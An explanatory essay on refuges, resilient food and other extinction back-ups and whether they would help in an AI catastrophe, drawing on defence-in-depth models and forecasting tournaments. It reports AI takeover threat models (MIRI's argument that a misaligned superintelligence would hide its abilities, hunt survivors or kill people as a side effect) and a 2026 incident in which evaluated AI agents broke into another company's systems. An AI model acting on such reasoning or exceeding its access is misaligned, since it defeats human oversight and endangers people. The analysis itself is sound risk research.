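# Refuges, emergency food and other measures against human extinction, and whether they would help in an AI catastrophe

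## What the extinction tail is and how AI might reach it

Measures against human extinction are preparations meant to keep some people alive, and able to rebuild, if efforts to prevent a catastrophe fail. They include isolated refuges, food that people could produce without normal sunlight, and stores of seeds and technical knowledge. Researchers devised most of them for nuclear war, asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions and pandemics. Specialists disagree about whether they would help in a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence. Some expect that an AI able to defeat humanity could also find and destroy any bunker. Others point out that AI might do its worst damage through a war, a disease or a failure of the power supply, which these preparations are meant to address.

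The extinction tail is the set of least likely and most severe outcomes, in which everyone dies or the survivors never recover.

### Degrees of catastrophe

A disaster, such as a flood or an earthquake, heavily damages one region while the rest of the world carries on and can send help. In 2022, the US Congress added a definition of roughly this level to the US Code, where a "catastrophic incident" is one that causes extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption in an area, sometimes with effects on the whole nation. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity or wrecks civilisation worldwide, whether or not anyone survives.

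Collapse without recovery is more severe. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define it as the permanent loss of the capacity to preserve or restore a viable human civilisation, although people may remain alive. By this definition, a collapse can last for centuries and still be recoverable, and failure to rebuild by a given date does not prove that the collapse is permanent. Extinction, in their strict sense, means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A catastrophe that killed billions but left some people alive would not meet this definition, even if the survivors were too few and scattered to sustain a population, though in that case extinction might only be delayed.

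Human extinction is hard to bring about because people live almost everywhere. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg observe that some groups go months without outside contact and that others hold several years' worth of food. To cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to reach all of these groups or stop the survivors from ever recovering. Their paper, *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), treats this resilience as the last of three layers of defence, after preventing a catastrophe and responding to one. Nobody has good figures for how often all three would fail. A 2015 survey by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, which the paper cites, gives probabilities between 0.00003% and 5% for different scenarios that could end in irreversible collapse, so the highest is more than 100,000 times the lowest.

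### Why some people plan for the last 1%

The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument for treating extinction as a separate problem. In 1984 he asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone, and to say where the larger difference lies. He thought most people would say it lies between peace and the war that kills 99%, since that accounts for nearly all the deaths. Parfit thought the difference between killing 99% and killing everyone was very much greater.

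Parfit argued that most of human history may still be ahead, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If one per cent of today's population survived a catastrophe, a little over 80 million people, their descendants might rebuild and live through that history, but extinction would end it. Parfit thought that people with quite different values could agree on the importance of this loss. Those who care about the total amount of happiness would object to losing an enormous amount of it, and those who care more about science, art and progress towards a just world would object to losing the highest achievements, which would probably have come in future centuries.

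The psychologist Stefan Schubert and colleagues at Oxford later put versions of the comparison to 1,251 members of the British public. The British Psychological Society reported that one group ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills 100%. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. This ranking doesn't settle Parfit's claim about how much worse extinction is than a catastrophe that some people survive.

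That claim depends on two further premises: that the survivors would recover, and that people not yet born should weigh heavily in present decisions. Someone who rejects the second premise can still want emergency food, because it would save people now alive, but will see little point in a refuge for a few hundred. If they accept both premises, they may value that refuge above measures that would save far more lives in a smaller disaster. Much of the disagreement over how to spend money on preparedness comes from these premises and would exist even without the risk from AI.

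### The measures, and how they differ from ordinary preparedness

Five kinds of preparation come up most often:

- Refuges are places where people are especially likely to outlive a global catastrophe, whether someone built them for that purpose or they simply lie far from everything else.
- Resilient food is food whose production depends little on the present climate, or which producers could scale up fast in a disaster.
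- Protection for vital workers, mainly good reusable masks, would let the few people who must leave home keep food, water and power running through an extreme pandemic.
- Continuity-of-government plans name successors and prepare shelters, so that a state can still govern after a devastating attack.
- Seed and knowledge vaults hold crop varieties and technical instructions for survivors who have lost their own.

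Governments, insurers and hospitals already prepare for emergencies smaller than extinction. On 14 July, the UK government published the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), its public list of the most serious risks to the country. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that government planners use a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk after excluding "highly unlikely extremes". For river flooding, that means two weeks of flooding in a large urban area and several weeks without electricity or telecommunications. For a pandemic of an unknown disease, it means half the population falling ill. Cyber attacks rank lower. The government rates the impact of a destructive attack on a water company's control systems as "moderate", even though recovery might take months. *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*,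 in Infosecurity Magazine, says that "moderate" means up to 200 deaths. Human extinction would get the same impact grade as a national power cut, because "catastrophic" is the highest grade available.

Excluding the extremes is sensible for most purposes, since a council that planned for extinction would neglect routine work such as maintaining drains. But ordinary plans therefore rely on the world outside the emergency being undamaged. They assume that tankers can bring water from the next region, that a cyber insurer will pay out and the client can buy new equipment, and that a hospital can open extra beds and its staff will come to work. In a global catastrophe, the next region may have no water either, and money may buy nothing. Preparations for the extinction tail have to work without outside help, perhaps for years.

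### Four routes from AI to the tail

AI systems now carry out long computing tasks with little supervision. METR, a nonprofit that tests them, rates tasks by how long people take to finish them, and by this measure the length of task that the best models can complete has grown exponentially. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, reports continued rapid gains in the skills that AI research requires and growing difficulty in measuring them. The models' judgement lags behind, however. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

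One way AI could lead to human extinction is by contributing to a nuclear war, even if no machine decides to start it. AI can help armed forces detect threats and advise commanders, but it can also shorten the time leaders have to check whether a warning is real. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how automated systems, human decisions and incomplete information could interact to cause escalation when there is pressure to respond. For people far from any target, the main danger would be that smoke from burning cities could dim the sun and cause harvests to fail worldwide. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, an annual survey of such dangers, has separate chapters on AI in military decision-making and weapons of mass destruction.

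AI might also help people make a pathogen. In this case the system can work as its makers intended, and the harm comes from the user. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, warned in October 2026 that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found that these models have become better at answering biology questions. They still struggled to design a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that carries genes into cells, from start to finish, as EconoTimes reported in *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). Good answers to biology questions don't show that a model can help someone succeed in a laboratory, so to measure the danger properly, researchers have to compare similar users with and without AI help.

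A failure of power and industry is the least dramatic route, but it is the one for which AI's abilities have advanced most visibly in recent weeks. On 1 December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies reported in *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) that two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test the AI Security Institute has built, which had no planted flaw for them to find. The UK government expects a national power cut to quickly cause failures in water, sewage, fuel distribution and communications. Failures could also spread without an attack if many services relied on the same faulty software. Blackouts of several days are disasters, but countries have survived them. To reach the tail, an outage would have to cover much of the world and last long enough for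 food production and distribution to break down, and something would then have to stop the survivors from rebuilding.

Finally, a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, could take control and kill or displace people. It might use a war, a pathogen or a blackout to do so, so this route overlaps with the other three. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt considers how many people would be likely to die in a takeover, which he defines as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power. People might die because killing them made the seizure easier or safer, because the AIs wanted them dead, or because the AIs built so much industry that the Earth could no longer support human life.

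Greenblatt assigns about a 15% chance of extinction to industrial growth, 4% to an active wish to kill and 5% to the takeover itself, for a total of around 25%. In the remaining cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which brings the average toll over all cases to roughly half of humanity. His estimates are no higher because keeping people alive would take very little of such AIs' resources, probably under a billionth of what they would eventually command, so even a faint motive to spare humans might be enough. He thinks some such motive is about 85% likely. One commenter on the post puts the likelihood at no more than 10–15%, which would make extinction look much more likely. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

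John Clark Levin, in his *Shortform* on the web forum LessWrong, disputes the spread of outcomes, expecting either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. This is partly because he thinks people would fight back rather than let factories gradually crowd them out. If he is right, food reserves and masks would be less useful, because they do most of their good in the middle cases, where many people die and many others might be saved.

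No AI has attempted anything on this scale. But in the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviewed the incident for the United Nations in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. People stopped the intrusion, and the panel blamed both neglected security practices and the way developers train agents. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

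### Losing control without losing lives

The panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer count on steering, containing or shutting down an AI system that acts on its own. This could become permanent and still leave everyone alive. Sienicki and Sienicki call that outcome permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and has no realistic way to regain it. It could follow a violent takeover, or it could come gradually, as people and institutions hand more and more decisions to systems that seem to decide better, until nobody can reverse the arrangement. People might be numerous and prosperous throughout. Congress limited "existential risk" in the US Code to human extinction, so the legal term excludes this outcome, although many philosophers would count it.

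A little notation, simplified from theirs, shows where preparations can make a difference. Let *p* be the probability that AI causes a global catastrophe, and *Q* the probability that humanity, once in that catastrophe, avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. Let *r* be the probability of reaching one of those outcomes with no such catastrophe along the way. The total risk is then

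*p* × (1 − *Q*) + *r*.

Prevention lowers *p*, while refuges and emergency food can raise *Q*. In an invented example where *p* is 10%, *Q* is 90% and *r* is 5%, the total is 6%. Preparations that raised *Q* to 95% would reduce the total to 5.5%. They would leave the 5% from *r* unchanged, because bunkers and food stores don't restore people's influence over how the world is run. The same limit can apply within a catastrophe. If people in a refuge survived an AI takeover but never regained any influence, the refuge would have prevented extinction without raising *Q*.

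## The case for strengthening every layer of defence

Refuges and food stores compete for money with efforts to prevent catastrophes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that a society with enough to spend should pay for both, and for the stage in between. Their model covers only extinction, not permanent disempowerment.

Events with an unprecedented feature often harm people, but almost none could kill everyone. The paper attributes this to three layers of defence. The first is prevention. People tend to avoid or discourage whatever hurts them, so a dangerous process can continue only if it needs little human help or overcomes that tendency. The second is response. Once the damage is obvious, people may work together to limit it, so the process must obstruct them or already have too much momentum to stop. The third is the resilience described earlier, which comes from people being widely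 scattered.

### How risks get past each layer

The paper classifies each risk three times, once for each layer. For prevention, it sorts risks by who sets them off and whether those people know what they are doing. Nobody sets off a natural risk, such as an asteroid. When a small group causes the harm, it is an unseen risk if they didn't know of the danger, an accident if they knew but did not intend the harm, and a malicious risk if they meant it. When millions of people are involved, the harm is a latent risk if nobody has noticed it yet, as when asbestos came into wide use before anyone realised it caused disease. In commons risks, people know about the damage but fail to coordinate, and in conflicts they inflict it on purpose. The remedy depends on the class, since a failsafe switch that can prevent an accident won't stop a terrorist.

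The response classes depend on how the damage grows. A large risk does global damage before anyone can react. A leverage risk grows in a few big steps, usually through a system that people built to concentrate power, such as a nuclear chain of command. A cascading risk, such as an epidemic, grows in many smaller steps, which gives people more chances to intervene. They can lose those chances if the threat stays hidden, moves very fast or makes cooperation harder. The response also has to survive the catastrophe, so the paper advises against using computers to store the plans for a power cut.

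The resilience classes, which the paper calls endgames, describe how a global catastrophe could finish off the survivors. They therefore set out what refuges, food and other back-ups must withstand:

- A ubiquity risk is present everywhere that people are or plausibly could be, like a deadly toxin spread through the whole atmosphere. The paper's suggested safeguard is settlements on other planets.
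- A vector risk travels with people, like a disease that spreads for a long time before it makes anyone ill. It may miss submarine crews, isolated peoples and anyone already in a self-sufficient shelter.
- An agency risk comes from someone or something deliberately trying to reach everyone, which could be a group of humans or a machine.
- A habitat risk damages the environment until it can't easily support human life. Dust from an asteroid impact, for example, might stop crops from growing for years.
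- A capability risk removes an ability that society needs in the long run. A civilisation that collapsed and never rebuilt might die out centuries later from something it could once have prevented.

Agency risk poses a special difficulty for planners because a deliberate attacker can anticipate survival plans and work against them, whereas a pathogen or a dust cloud does not change course when someone builds a shelter. Whether a hostile AI would manage to reach everyone is a separate dispute.

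Cotton-Barratt and colleagues apply their scheme to five examples:

| Example | Origin | Scaling | Endgame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered pandemic | Malicious | Cascading | Vector |
| An asteroid strike causes an impact winter | Natural | Large | Habitat |
| A false alarm starts a nuclear war, and nuclear winter follows | Accident | Leverage | Habitat |
| A conventional proxy war turns nuclear, and civilisation never recovers | Conflict | Leverage | Capability |
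| An AI agent improves unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them interfering with its goals | Unseen | Leverage | Agency |

The two nuclear wars involve the same weapons but call for different back-ups. The first calls for food produced without normal sunlight, and the second for the knowledge and tools to rebuild. The AI example counts as unseen because, in 2020, nobody knew of a machine-learning algorithm that could behave this way. Developers now openly study the danger, so by the paper's definitions it has moved closer to an accident. AI could also contribute to other scenarios in the table, for instance by helping the terrorists design their pathogen or by producing the false alarm. Knowing that a risk involves AI is therefore not enough to decide which back-up to build.

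### Multiplying the layers

To cause extinction, a risk has to get past all three layers. The paper writes the probability of this as

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*.

Here *c* is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe, *g* is the probability that such a catastrophe becomes global, and *e* is the probability that the global catastrophe ends in extinction. (In the simpler notation used earlier, *p* was the probability of a global catastrophe, which here is *c* × *g*.)

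Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves *p*. The effect of an absolute change depends on the other two factors. For example, lowering *c* by 0.1 lowers *p* by 0.1 × *g* × *e*, which is very little if *g* and *e* are small. So for any given risk, it is more useful to compare how many times the available money could halve each factor.

A factor close to 1 is usually a poor candidate for reduction. If *e* is 0.9, humanity has a 10% chance of surviving a global catastrophe of that kind, and halving *e* means raising that chance to 55%. If *e* is 0.01, halving it means raising the chance of survival from 99% to 99.5%. The paper gives the example of the middle factor for a large asteroid. An impact big enough to cause a catastrophe would very probably cause a global one, and there may be little anyone could do about that, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing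 food.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that nuclear winter has *c* = 0.1, *g* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.01. Its extinction risk is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. If hostile AI has *c* = 0.05, *g* = 0.8 and *e* = 0.9, its extinction risk is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.036, or about 1 in 28. Lowering *e* for AI from 0.9 to 0.8 would cut that risk by 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.004, which is eight times the whole extinction risk from nuclear winter. On these numbers, a poor refuge against AI would do more to prevent extinction than a perfect food supply after a nuclear war, although the food would save far more lives. But the refuge would have to double humanity's chance of survival, from 10% to 20%, against an opponent trying to stop it, which may be impossible. Halving the chance that the AI catastrophe starts would cut the risk by 0.018, more than four times as much as the refuge would.

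The case for spending on every layer also depends on diminishing returns, meaning that the easiest improvements come first and each later one costs more. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first halving of *c* costs £1 million, the first halving of *g* £4 million and the first halving of *e* £8 million, and that each further halving of a factor costs twice as much as the last. With £3 million, the best plan is to spend everything on prevention, which buys two halvings of *c*. With £35 million, the best plan is to buy four halvings of *c*, two of *g* and one of *e*, which reduces *p* to 1/128 of its original value. Spending the same £35 million only on prevention would buy five halvings and reduce *p* to 1/32.

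The argument therefore supports spreading money across the layers of defence only when the total budget is large. A government could do this, but a small charity might do best to fund a single layer. The paper also does not settle how to divide money between different risks.

### What forecasts imply about the last layer

Nobody can measure *e* directly, but forecasts give a rough idea of it. If the same people estimate both the probability of a global catastrophe from some cause (*c* × *g*) and the probability of extinction from that cause (*c* × *g* × *e*), dividing the second by the first gives *e*.

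The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), run by the Forecasting Research Institute between June and October 2022, collected forecasts of both catastrophe and extinction. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The AI forecasts below come from Rose Hadshar's report, those for nuclear weapons from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, and those for pathogens from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The table shows each group's median forecasts for 2100, with the ratio between them in the last column.

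| Cause | Forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Implied *e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Engineered pathogens | Biorisk experts | 3% | 1% | 33% |
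| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Natural pathogens | Biorisk experts | 0.85% | 0.01% | 1% |

Both groups thought an AI catastrophe much more likely than a nuclear one to end in extinction, but their figures imply that at least 5,000 people would survive in three-quarters or more of AI catastrophes. Teams justified low estimates partly by arguing that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them.

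The division also shows where the groups disagreed. On AI, they disagreed mainly about whether a catastrophe would happen. The experts thought one nearly six times as likely as the superforecasters did, but the two groups' values of *e* differ by a factor of only 1.4. On engineered pathogens, they disagreed mostly about whether anyone would survive a catastrophe. The experts' probability of catastrophe was about four times as high as the superforecasters', and their *e* was 27 times as high, though that last figure rests on only seven experts. This disagreement is hard to explain because the organisers asked about engineered pathogens in a separate survey and did not collect reasons, for fear of spreading dangerous information. For nuclear weapons, the institute suspects that the groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of a war.

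These ratios are rough, because dividing one median by another is not the same as asking each person for *e*. An average can also hide very different cases. The mechanisms teams discussed for AI ranged from nanobots to attacks on the supply chain. Suppose that a fifth of AI catastrophes involved a hostile system and had an *e* of 0.9, while the rest had an *e* of 0.01. The average would be 0.19, close to the superforecasters' 18%, but about 96% of the extinction risk would come from the fifth of cases in which back-ups are least likely to work.

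The implied *e* for AI also grows with the forecasting period. For the superforecasters it is 1% by 2030, 4% by 2050 and 18% by 2100. They may have expected later AI systems to be more thorough, but some of the increase may come from the way people choose very small numbers. Their *e* for nuclear weapons also rises, from 0.2% to 2%, and there is no similarly obvious reason for nuclear weapons to become harder to survive.

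Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) directly estimates something close to *e*. On this public forecasting site, 309 forecasters gave a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe would reduce the population by 95% or more. The forecast was 65% in about September 2024, when Metaculus also showed 8% for a biological catastrophe and, on another page, 5% for a nuclear one. A 95% fall would still leave about 400 million people, so the chance of extinction should be lower than these figures. Like the tournament's forecasts, they put AI well above nuclear war, but the AI forecast has fallen by more than half, which makes it a weak basis for a budget.

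Newer expert forecasts update *c* × *g* but not *e*, because the published results include no probability of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that used the same definition of catastrophe. The median expert gave an AI catastrophe by 2100 a probability of 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the rapid case, the median probability of a catastrophe from any cause was 15%.

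It is hard to know how far to trust the 2022 numbers. AI reached gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the experts had given it 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated AI progress on three other benchmarks. These errors matter for the totals because, in a follow-up survey, superforecasters raised their probability of extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that human-level AI arrives by 2070. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, which scored the first 38 questions with known answers, found almost no correlation between accuracy about the near future and views on long-run risk. So the superforecasters' errors on AI progress don't show that the experts' *e* is better.

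*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, barely moved either side. The wording of a question can have a much larger effect. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million, as a reader noted beneath the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. An institute employee replied that the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's own forecasters. But if asking for odds lowered their extinction estimates more than their catastrophe estimates, it would also lower *e*.

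### When layers fail together

The formula holds for any risk, provided that each factor accounts for how the earlier layers failed. Estimating each layer separately can easily give the wrong answer. Suppose a future AI is equally likely to be weak or strong. The weak one has a 10% chance of getting past each layer and the strong one 90%. On average, each layer has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying the three chances together gives 12.5%. The correct answer is the average of 0.1³ and 0.9³, or 36.5%, almost three times as high. If an AI has already defeated prevention and response, it is probably the strong one, so the last layer will probably fail too.

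This matters most for agency risks, because the same abilities could help an AI escape its developers, defeat the people trying to contain it and find survivors. An asteroid's size affects both the initial damage and the length of the winter, but an asteroid can't search for food stores. In the invented example, a back-up that works only against the weak AI would barely change the total, because the weak AI contributes just 0.05 of the 36.5 percentage points.

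Measures can also interact. Traffic restrictions during a pandemic might weaken resilience by delaying research on a treatment, but they might also make it harder for a malicious group to act. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention this example but leave such interactions out of their calculation.

They give more attention to how one catastrophe can damage the defences against another. The deadliest accident in aviation history happened when two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic there, and the congestion stopped planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Similarly, humanity might survive a nuclear war and then succumb to a pandemic that it could otherwise have controlled. Smaller wars can weaken the layers by making countries less willing to cooperate, and growing specialisation can leave communities unable to manage alone.

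Forecasts that list causes separately have trouble with such sequences. If AI helps to start a nuclear war, it is unclear whether the deaths should be counted under AI or nuclear war. Experts in the 2026 survey disagreed. Those who attributed a large share of catastrophic risk to AI argued that AI is becoming part of every route to catastrophe, while others saw the main non-AI dangers as substantial on their own. The choice matters little to someone planning food stores or masks, because a back-up for nuclear winter works the same way whatever started the war.

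### Whether the earlier layers deserve more

Vasco Grilo, in *Saving lives in normal times is better to improve the longterm future* (2024), objects that a measure's value depends on how likely people are to need it. Prevention deals with common, milder events, while resilience helps only in rare, extreme ones. Grilo accepts that halving any factor halves the extinction risk, but doubts that extinction risk is the right thing to minimise. On this view, prevention should probably get more money than response, and response more than resilience.

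The argument uses the ratio *R* of the population at the start of a year to the population at its end, so *R* is 10 if 90% of people die. Grilo assumes that saving a life is worth more when fewer people remain, in proportion to *R*, and that it always costs the same. Catastrophes become rarer as they become more severe, following a power law in which the probability density is proportional to *R*^−(α+1). Multiplying value by probability density gives

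*R* × *R*^−(α+1) = *R*^−α,

which falls as *R* rises. From the superforecasters' overall forecasts of 9.05% for catastrophe and 1% for extinction by 2100, Grilo calculates that α is 0.153. The result is then about 35% as high when the surviving population is a thousandth of the size.

That result compares single points on a curve, whereas a refuge or a food store would help across a range of severities. A commenter called Stan pointed out that comparing heights on the curve ignores the width of such ranges, which could matter near extinction. Under Grilo's assumptions, with α at 0.153, a year in which between 99.9% and 99.99% of people die is about half as likely as one in which between 90% and 99% die. But each life saved in it counts for a hundred times as much, so the more severe range carries about fifty times the expected value. Measured this way, the model supports preparing for the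 extremes. Grilo conceded that ranges may be the better unit for war deaths, but the original conclusion still holds for them, because very deadly wars are much rarer and Grilo counted each life equally.

Cotton-Barratt raised a different problem in the same discussion. The very largest events sometimes have a separate cause and are more common than a power law based on smaller events predicts. Statisticians call these events "dragon kings", and Cotton-Barratt thought a powerful new technology could produce one. Grilo replied that years in which war kills between about 0.01% and 0.1% of the world's population are indeed more common than a power law predicts, but that beyond this range, the frequency falls faster than a power law predicts. There are no data on catastrophes that kill most of humanity, so we can't tell from past wars whether AI catastrophes would follow the same pattern.

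Cotton-Barratt accepted part of the objection. The paper covers only how to reduce the risk of extinction, but prevention and response also serve many of society's other aims. Cotton-Barratt therefore agreed that society should give both, and especially prevention, a larger share than the paper's reasoning alone would suggest.

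## The case that no back-up survives a hostile superintelligence

Some researchers think only prevention could work against an AI catastrophe, so they would go further than giving it a larger share. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied how to control advanced AI for two decades. In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments soon intervene aggressively. They want to prevent the building of superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people at everything, including science and war. If they are right, refuges and food stores would save nobody from a superintelligence.

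### From takeover to extinction

The argument starts with a superintelligence whose goals differ from what its makers intended. MIRI expects this because developers train AI systems rather than designing them, and have no reliable way to put a particular goal into a system or to check that it is there. Applied to a refuge, the rest of the argument has four steps:

1. The AI gains uncontested control of the world.
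2. It can foresee how people might try to survive, and act against them.
3. It has unlimited time, whereas a refuge must stay hidden and supplied throughout.
4. Even if it never looks for anyone, its industry makes the planet uninhabitable.

The case that a superintelligence would gain uncontested control rests mainly on speed. MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at 10,000 times the normal human pace, which would get through about 200 years of work every week. MIRI accepts that experiments would slow them down, but expects a superintelligence to rely on simulations and on very small machines or engineered microbes, which can run tests much faster than human-sized equipment. MIRI also expects it to hide its abilities until it could win. It might prepare many ways of taking over at once, and only one would have to succeed.

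MIRI compares such a system with Stockfish, the leading chess program, which plays to win without any hostility and changes its plan whenever an opponent blocks it. Chess is a limited guide because both players see the whole board and a program can test millions of moves without playing them. Nobody knows how far thinking can replace experiments in biology or engineering. Lawfare's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, lists three questions the book leaves unsettled, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

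### Pursuit

An AI that had won would still have a reason to look for survivors. Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), points out that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. Killing survivors sounds easier to him than watching them indefinitely while they try to evade surveillance.

Most refuges exist so that survivors can rebuild, but the better a refuge equips them to do so, the more reason a hostile AI has to destroy it. A shelter full of engineers and technical manuals might eventually produce another AI, while an isolated fishing village is unlikely to.

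Hiding a refuge would be difficult. Builders leave permits, invoices and delivery records, and satellites photograph the digging. Anyone who publishes a design to attract funding also makes it available to the AI. The people inside would have to stay hidden for as long as the AI remained in control. If the AI had a 1% chance of finding them each year, the refuge would have a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 years.

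### Side effects

The other argument is that an AI could kill everyone without looking for them. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares described AIs that use the world's resources for their own purposes, so that "we die as a side effect". MIRI expects a superintelligence to build machines that build more machines, and thinks the resulting waste and heat could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months.

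How soon energy use could overheat the Earth depends on how fast it grows. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Generating as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the sun would make it roughly 50°C hotter, and thirteen doublings of energy use would generate more than that. Thirteen doublings take about 300 years if energy use grows by 3% a year, but six months if it doubles every fortnight, which is about the pace that MIRI's claim requires. The AI would also need nuclear power or energy collected in space, because solar panels on the ground mostly capture energy that would have warmed the Earth anyway.

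The planet could also freeze. Soares suggests that an AI might surround the sun with a Dyson sphere, equipment that captures all its light. Leaving a gap for the Earth would sacrifice only about 0.000000045% of the sun's output, but Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that an AI wouldn't leave one just because the loss is small. The same share of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky gives as $170 billion, is $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* adds that an AI might cool its surroundings almost to absolute zero to compute more efficiently, or take the planets apart for raw materials.

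A bunker fails for different reasons in the two arguments. If the AI pursues survivors, it can find the bunker, so a planner would want secrecy, many small sites and occupants who pose no threat. None of this helps against side effects, which could kill the occupants even if the AI didn't know the bunker existed. The bunker would have to withstand conditions that never improve. A shelter with ten years of food might outlast the cold after a nuclear war, but here the food would run out and it would be worse outside than when the occupants went in. They would also need to get rid of the heat from their bodies and machines, which becomes harder as the surrounding rock warms. In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' terms, pursuit is an agency risk, while side effects are closer to a habitat risk with no end.

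### What it implies for policy

If all this is correct, *e*, the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction, is close to 1 for a hostile superintelligence, and no affordable back-up would lower it. Response would probably fail as well, so the money should go to prevention.

MIRI wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, with tight control over the hardware, until scientists agree that they can build it safely. It thinks the research might take several generations and that the most urgent task is to create an "off switch" for advanced AI. Governments would find out who is developing it, track the chips and confine the work to a limited number of monitored sites. They would also settle in advance who can order a shutdown and how to carry it out.

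Resilience could still matter in a catastrophe that kills many people without a superintelligence taking over, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic that AI helped to start. MIRI itself promotes the off switch partly for resilience to smaller AI failures, such as systems that get stuck in a loop and slow down the internet. So someone who accepts the whole argument can still pay for emergency food, as long as they don't count it as protection against superintelligence.

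### Whether anyone would be out of reach

According to one participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, perhaps the most common argument there against extinction by AI was that killing nearly everyone is difficult. The forecasters thought remote populations might survive even a nuclear or biological attack directed by an AI. RAND researchers writing in Scientific American also saw isolated communities as the main obstacle to extinction by disease, and thought the species could eventually recover from a few thousand survivors.

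They also doubted that an AI would bother with people who posed no threat. This answers the argument from pursuit fairly well, at least for people who never try to rebuild, but it doesn't answer the argument from side effects. As AISafety.info points out, the damage from an expanding industrial civilisation wouldn't stop at a fixed distance, and remote islanders need a habitable climate as much as anyone else.

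The forecasters may have paid little attention to side effects because they didn't expect AI to transform the economy. AISafety.info's *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports that the superforecasters gave only a 3.75% chance that AI would cause economic growth of at least 15% in a single year by 2070. A factory system that doubles every fortnight would grow far faster than that. The forecasters' argument about remote populations is therefore better evidence about AI-directed wars and plagues than about a world that AI has already rebuilt for itself.

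### Whether the AI would want everyone dead

In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano challenged Soares's view of an AI's motive for killing people. He thought a takeover had roughly a 50% chance of killing billions of people, which he considered unacceptable, but he disagreed that those deaths were nearly certain. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. He thought keeping the Earth habitable would delay the AI's expansion, probably by closer to a month than a year.

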